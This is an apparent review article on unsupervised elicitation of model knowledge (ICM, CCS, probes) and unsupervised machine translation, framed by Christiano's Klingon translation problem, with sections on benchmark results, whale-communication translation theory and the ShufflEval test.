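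Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, often eight, and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, especially early on, so that it can recover from a bad start.

The table gives the percentage accuracy that Wen and colleagues reported for Llama 3 models. The right-hand column gives accuracy after training on labels from outside the model.

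| Task | ICM | CCS | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K: checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca: choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7 | not given | 80.5 |

ICM did better than the Alpaca labels, which came from ordinary human annotators, and nearly as well as the other outside labels, which were the benchmarks' correct answers. Wen and colleagues thought these results looked too good to be true, so they copied the data into a file without labels and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings separately with different code.

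*Unsupervised Elicitation*, an Anthropic post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, also describes a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Haiku whose reward model learned from ICM labels. Another Anthropic model, trained to judge replies, rated it above a version whose reward model learned from human labels. In a later revision of the paper, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two versions scored the same on average, with the unsupervised one better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. The judge was a model in both cases, so the comparisons do not settle which version people should trust.

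Guessing bloggers' gender comes closest to the Klingon case. Human annotators guessed correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so the model drew on knowledge that human supervisors would mostly lack. But the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the model's answers, and the model had learned from a great deal of text by people who said whether they were men or women.

ICM can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at finding their preference. It also struggles with long inputs, because it has to show the model many labelled examples at once. People still have to describe the task and check that the model has understood the description as they meant it. In the Klingon case that check is missing, and labels that all follow from one wrong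 dictionary could still predict one another very well.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why methods like ICM work. A coherent set of answers is one to which the pretrained model assigns high probability as a whole, so the model can encode it briefly. Favouring such answers acts like favouring simple hypotheses, with the pretrained model defining what is simple. Learning the prior has a similar structure, except that people judge what is plausible. On this account, coherence is a good guide when the pretrained model closely matches the process that produced the data. There is less reason to expect such a match for translations between English and Klingon if the model has seen the two languages only separately.

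### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. One of the team, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. The team tested CCS and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models, along with a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They also tested probes trained on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would also work on hard tasks.

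They built datasets with three difficulties that the standard ones lack:

- **A distraction more prominent than truth.** In some maths problems a character endorses one of the solutions at random. Other tests use political statements, where the prompt asks about accuracy but the model also represents whether a statement leans left or right.
- **Lopsided examples.** In one test, 99 or 100 per cent of the computer commands available for training are safe, and the method has to rank malicious ones below them.
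- **Questions with no definite answer.** Maths solutions are mixed with political value judgments, and a good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. With the political statements, most methods tracked political leaning even when the prompt specified factual accuracy, much as the earlier probes had tracked Alice's opinion. The models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were small by 2026 standards, so some of the failures may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The results still show that high scores on tidy benchmarks are weak evidence that a method will work on messier problems.

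All three difficulties would arise in translating Klingon. Fluent English may be more prominent to the model than accurate English. Almost every English sentence is a wrong translation of a given Klingon one, so a random collection of candidates would contain almost entirely wrong ones. Some Klingon idioms also have no English translation.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combines several unsupervised probes, in case at least one detects the right concept. The other trains a probe on both labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones. Someone training a model to translate Klingon could try something similar, using labelled French examples to teach the model what counts as a translation before turning to Klingon. In the experiments, both remedies helped sometimes but not reliably.

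## Translation without parallel data, 2017 to 2026

Machine translation researchers had been working on the literal version of Christiano's problem since before he posed it. In 2017 two teams showed that a neural network could learn to translate between English and French from unmatched text alone. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, and Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, used much the same three ingredients:

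1. A shared representation. The system gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear around it. French words form a pattern of vectors much like the English one, so a program can look for the transformation that lays one pattern over the other. Words that land close together make a rough dictionary.
2. Denoising. An encoder turns a sentence in either language into vectors in the shared space, and a decoder turns them back into words. Training damages a sentence and rewards the network for restoring it. Lample and colleagues deleted each word with a probability of 10 per cent and moved the others by up to three places. Without the damage, the network would just learn to copy.
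3. Back-translation. The system translates a real English sentence into its own, probably bad, French. It then gets the bad French as input and learns to produce the real English. It does the same starting from French. The target is always something a person wrote, and progress in one direction provides better practice material for the other.

Researchers usually score the results with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. It takes the shares p₁ to p₄ of the machine's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human version, and combines them as

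BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼,

where B is 1 unless the machine's version is too short. A perfect match scores 100. If the human wrote "a great success for the fleet today" and the machine wrote "a minor success for the fleet today", the four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and the score is 64. That is far above anything these systems achieved, for a translation that gets the main point wrong.

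Lample and colleagues scored 32.8 on Multi30k, a set of short image captions, and 15.1 on WMT, a standard set of news articles, translating between English and French. The WMT score matched that of a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentences. Artetxe and colleagues scored 15.56 from French to English. A year later, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reached 28.1 from English to French. Christiano was writing about these methods in 2020.

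### A dictionary that survives every round trip

Suppose that in Klingon *ka* means "great" and *mo* means "minor", but the system has learned them the wrong way round. It translates a *ka* victory as "a minor victory", then translates "minor" back to *ka*. Likewise, it translates an English "great victory" as a *mo* victory, then back to "great victory". Both round trips restore the original, so back-translation does not correct the error.

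The same holds for any consistent exchange of words. If T is the correct translation from Klingon to English and S shuffles English words, then applying T and S and undoing both always returns the original sentence. A language with 1,000 interchangeable words has 1,000! dictionaries that pass the test, only one of which is right. Lample and colleagues knew that a shared space does not force sentences to correspond correctly. They still used round-trip BLEU to choose between versions of their system, because it tracked true BLEU well. They could establish this only because human translations of French were available.

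Word frequencies can distinguish the correct dictionary from the swapped one. Suppose English writers use "great" three times as often as "minor", and a Klingon text contains *ka* 300 times and *mo* 100 times. If Klingons use the two ideas in the same proportion as English writers, these counts favour the correct dictionary by 3²⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁹⁵ to 1. But if Klingons call most of their victories minor, so that *mo* appears 300 times and *ka* 100 times, the same calculation favours the swapped dictionary by the same factor. More text with these proportions would further increase the odds in favour of the wrong dictionary.

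Context is a richer clue, since "minor" goes with "injury" and "great" with "emperor", but using it assumes that Klingon words appear in similar contexts to their English counterparts. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for French and English newspapers, which report many of the same events. French and English also share digits, which Artetxe and colleagues used to start their dictionary. They chose their settings in trial runs on Spanish and English, for which they had translations. A Klingon translator could copy those settings but could not check whether they suited Klingon.

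### What language models added

The first systems were small networks built specially for translation. A year after Christiano's post, OpenAI researchers tried the general-purpose models he had in mind. In *Unsupervised neural machine translation with generative language models only*, Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to translate about a thousand sentences in each direction. They put a few of these translations into a smaller model's prompt as examples and used it to translate millions more sentences. They then trained the smaller model to produce such translations without examples, and finished with 40 rounds of back-translation.

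These are the BLEU scores for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Stage | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with three examples | 14.3 | 23.0 |
| Trained on its own translations | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| After a first pass of back-translation | 34.7 | 30.5 |
| After 40 rounds | 39.1 | 35.4 |

With more text and GPT-3 supplying the initial translations, the English-to-French score reached 42.1, a record for unsupervised systems. Using human translations in the initial prompts made almost no difference to the final result.

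The quick improvement in writing French suggested to Han and colleagues that the models were "merely misaligned rather than deficient in knowledge about French". This is close to Christiano's picture of GPT and Klingon. But as they acknowledged, the training data almost certainly included French passages next to their English translations, so the models may have learned to translate from those examples.

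*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found over 30 million translated sentence pairs across 44 languages in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Only 0.34 per cent of the training texts contained a pair, but there were thousands of pairs for every language studied. An ordinary translation system trained on the French pairs performed almost as well as one trained on the same number of professionally collected pairs.

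Briakou and colleagues tested how much the pairs mattered by training smaller models with and without them. When the models translated from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt, removing the pairs lowered a one-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1 and an eight-billion-parameter model's from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models therefore seem to depend less on translated text, although automatic filters miss some of it and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

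### Training without the bilingual text

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, and removed every document they detected as containing both languages. These documents made up about 2 per cent of the text, but removing them lowered average BLEU from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring instead the far more numerous documents that merely mixed the languages raised it to 12.4.

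The model trained without bilingual documents failed partly because it often didn't attempt the translation. Asked for German, it wrote German only 44 per cent of the time and mostly repeated the English otherwise. Even when it did write German, it scored 7.7, against 17.4 for the ordinary model. Its translations kept who did what to whom but lost details. "Immediately" disappeared from one sentence, and "kids" became "family" in another. Shao and colleagues describe the missing information as how, when, why and to what degree something happened. That would include the difference between a great success and a minor one.

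They also checked how often, in a middle layer of the models, the representation closest to that of an English sentence or word belonged to its correct translation. Removing bilingual documents reduced this only from 93.7 to 92.5 per cent for whole sentences, but from 68.7 to 55.1 per cent for single words.

Translated text also mattered in other experiments. *OpenSeal* (2026) trained a model further on Southeast Asian languages, and replacing translated sentences with unmatched text reduced its score for translating into English from 38.0 to 23.2. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model whose English–Chinese translations all came early in training lost the ability to translate after they ran out. The model presumably retained both languages, so this looks more like the loss of a habit of translating than a loss of knowledge.

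Christiano's premise was that a model fluent in two languages should be able to translate between them, even if it might not do so when asked. The sentence-level result supports this, because models trained on separate texts learn to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. But some of the knowledge needed for an accurate translation seems to be weaker or absent, not just unexpressed, so the word-level result counts against the premise. Running Han's back-translation on Shao's models would help to show whether the knowledge is missing or only unexpressed, since their scores would recover only if the knowledge was there.

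None of these experiments reproduces the Klingon case. Shao's test prompts each included five translated examples, so even the 9.8 score relied on some parallel data. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages with no deliberately added parallel data, but its training data accidentally included small amounts. French, German and Spanish also share an alphabet, many names and much of their subject matter with English. A larger model might do better than Shao's, but an alien language would be harder to translate.

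Today's chatbots translate well, but this does not solve Christiano's problem, because they have read millions of translations and someone who knows both languages can point out their mistakes. Automatic checks also need systems that already handle both languages. For example, *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) screens translated test questions with four signals it calls proxies: a quality-scoring model, a comparison of sentence vectors, back-translation through an independent system, and a judge from another model family.

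### Whales and other languages with no answer key

The clicks of sperm whales may be the nearest real counterpart to Klingon. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues asked under what conditions someone could learn to translate them from recordings alone. They define a correct translation as what an imaginary mermaid fluent in both languages would say. Where English has no words for a whale's meaning, she might say "something about echolocation".

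The theory's two main assumptions are that the mermaid's translator is one of a known set of candidates and that a "prior" can score how plausible any English text is as a translation. A language model given information about whales could serve as the prior. The learner translates all the recordings with each candidate and keeps the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall.

In one version of the theory, the two languages need have nothing in common except that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are absurd in both. A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible whale remark into nonsense, which exposes the error. If a share α of possible texts is nonsense, a translator that gets a share *e* of remarks wrong has a probability of roughly (1 − α*e*)ᵐ of producing no nonsense in *m* remarks. With N candidate translators, the error rate that can go undetected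 is therefore about ln N / (α*m*). The proven bound has the same form with larger constants.

Suppose the candidates are all the ways of matching 170 words with 170 meanings, and a tenth of texts are nonsense. The proved bound then guarantees an error below 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, after about 4.3 million texts, provided the language has at least 68 million possible texts. That would be a large sample of whale communication. The theory's most surprising result is that the error falls with more data at much the same rate as it would if someone supplied the correct translations. The theory does not estimate how long a computer would need to search the candidates.

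The other version of the theory uses a web of facts. Suppose the Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd eog bennog*, and English texts say that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat small crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* occurs in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark", and the other words follow. The error is at most of the order of

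log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m).

Here n and r are the numbers of things discussed in English and in the other language, d is the average number of facts about each thing, and α now measures how far the two webs agree. More text shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks when the languages are richer or their webs agree more, so a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one. Two words that occupy the same place in the web can't be told apart, however much text is available.

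Goldwasser and colleagues think a consistently wrong translator would eventually be caught in a "web of deceit". In their example, a whale says it has just returned from the reef, where there were many sea turtles. A translator that changes "reef" to "ocean basin" throughout produces fluent English, but GPT-3 assigns the result about a thousandth of the probability it assigns the correct translation, presumably because turtles do not live at the bottom of the ocean. In a comment on *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, a reader had suggested a similar test, in which the translator translates the second half of a text and is scored by the probability GPT assigns to the result as a continuation of the first half.

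It is less clear that web text would expose the swapped dictionary. Exchanging "great" and "minor" rarely produces nonsense, because most victories could be either. The theory assumes that nonsense is scattered at random and so exposes every kind of error equally, which is not true of real nonsense. The prior can also be wrong about the whales. If they believed something that English speakers find absurd, the learner would favor a translator that made them sound sensible. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that fluent and consistent output does not show that a translation is correct. They imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

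Three of the four researchers later proposed a practical test, ShufflEval, in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025). The translator translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with a shuffled version and picks the one that reads better. A translator that invents fluent English for each turn should score about 0.5, because the invented turns would be unrelated to one another. A higher score is evidence that the translation preserves some of the original meaning.

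ShufflEval was tested on languages that do have reference translations. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little online text, and GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs. Across the fifteen translators, average ShufflEval scores correlated at 0.96 with scores based on the English versions of the articles. For ten artificial languages, the correlation was 0.78. For single articles it was only 0.54, so the test is better for ranking translators than for checking a particular translation.

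GPT-5 invented the artificial languages, was one of the translators and judged the results, and each translator's prompt included a description of the language. The experiment shows that the test can distinguish better translators from worse ones, but not that anyone can decipher a language this way. Paradise and colleagues did not try the test on whales. They point out that it would fail a perfect translator of cows that only ever say "I'm here. Where are you?", because the order of such remarks doesn't matter. It would also give full marks to a translator that understood only numbers, if each turn began with the next number. The swapped dictionary would probably do well too, because a story still has a beginning and an end after every "great" has become "minor".

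Playing sounds to the whales and watching what they do might resolve such cases. Paradise and colleagues argue that, at first, such experiments are rarely worth the cost or the distress to the animals. In their model, if a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, learning from recordings on a quarter of the budget raises the loss by at most about 0.05. But that loss measures how implausible a translation is, so plausible mistakes don't add to it. They say interaction could be especially useful in some cases, including fine distinctions.

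Codes invented by AI systems offer another test, because researchers can see what the messages are about. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applied unsupervised translation to messages AI agents had developed to describe images to each other. The translations captured the main objects or themes but not all the details, and Shao's models failed in the same way. Messages with a more varied and less predictable vocabulary seemed harder to translate. This seems to conflict with the theory that complex languages are easier to translate, though the theory measures complexity by facts and possible texts, not by vocabulary.

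### Christiano's three complaints

The systems of 2017 and 2018 could not state their uncertainty, which was the first complaint. They produced only a single sentence, and adding an explanation would have lowered their BLEU scores. A modern chatbot can easily write that a word seems to mean something like a frog but that it isn't sure, so the ability to express uncertainty no longer seems to be the obstacle. But checking whether that stated uncertainty matches how often the model is wrong still requires the right answers, and neither the whale theory nor ShufflEval supplies them for individual words.

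Han and colleagues made progress on the second complaint, that existing methods do not use everything the model understands. The same 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 14.3 to 39.1 BLEU in French without being shown any new human translations. But this gain does not show how much of the model's understanding is still unused. Briakou and colleagues found that merely naming the target language in that language, "Français" instead of "French", greatly improved PaLM's translations out of English, so earlier tests had underestimated what it could do. Better translations reveal such a gap in French, but nobody would know about one in Klingon.

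The third complaint, that the methods work only for translation, has held up best. Han and colleagues say that back-translation could apply to any task that a model can learn in both directions. Describing a program and writing a program from its description might qualify. Christiano's example of a model judging that a business plan will make money does not, because nobody can reconstruct the plan from the judgment. A plausibility test would not help much either, since it would favour judgments people already find believable, whereas a model that knows more than they do is most useful when it disagrees with them.
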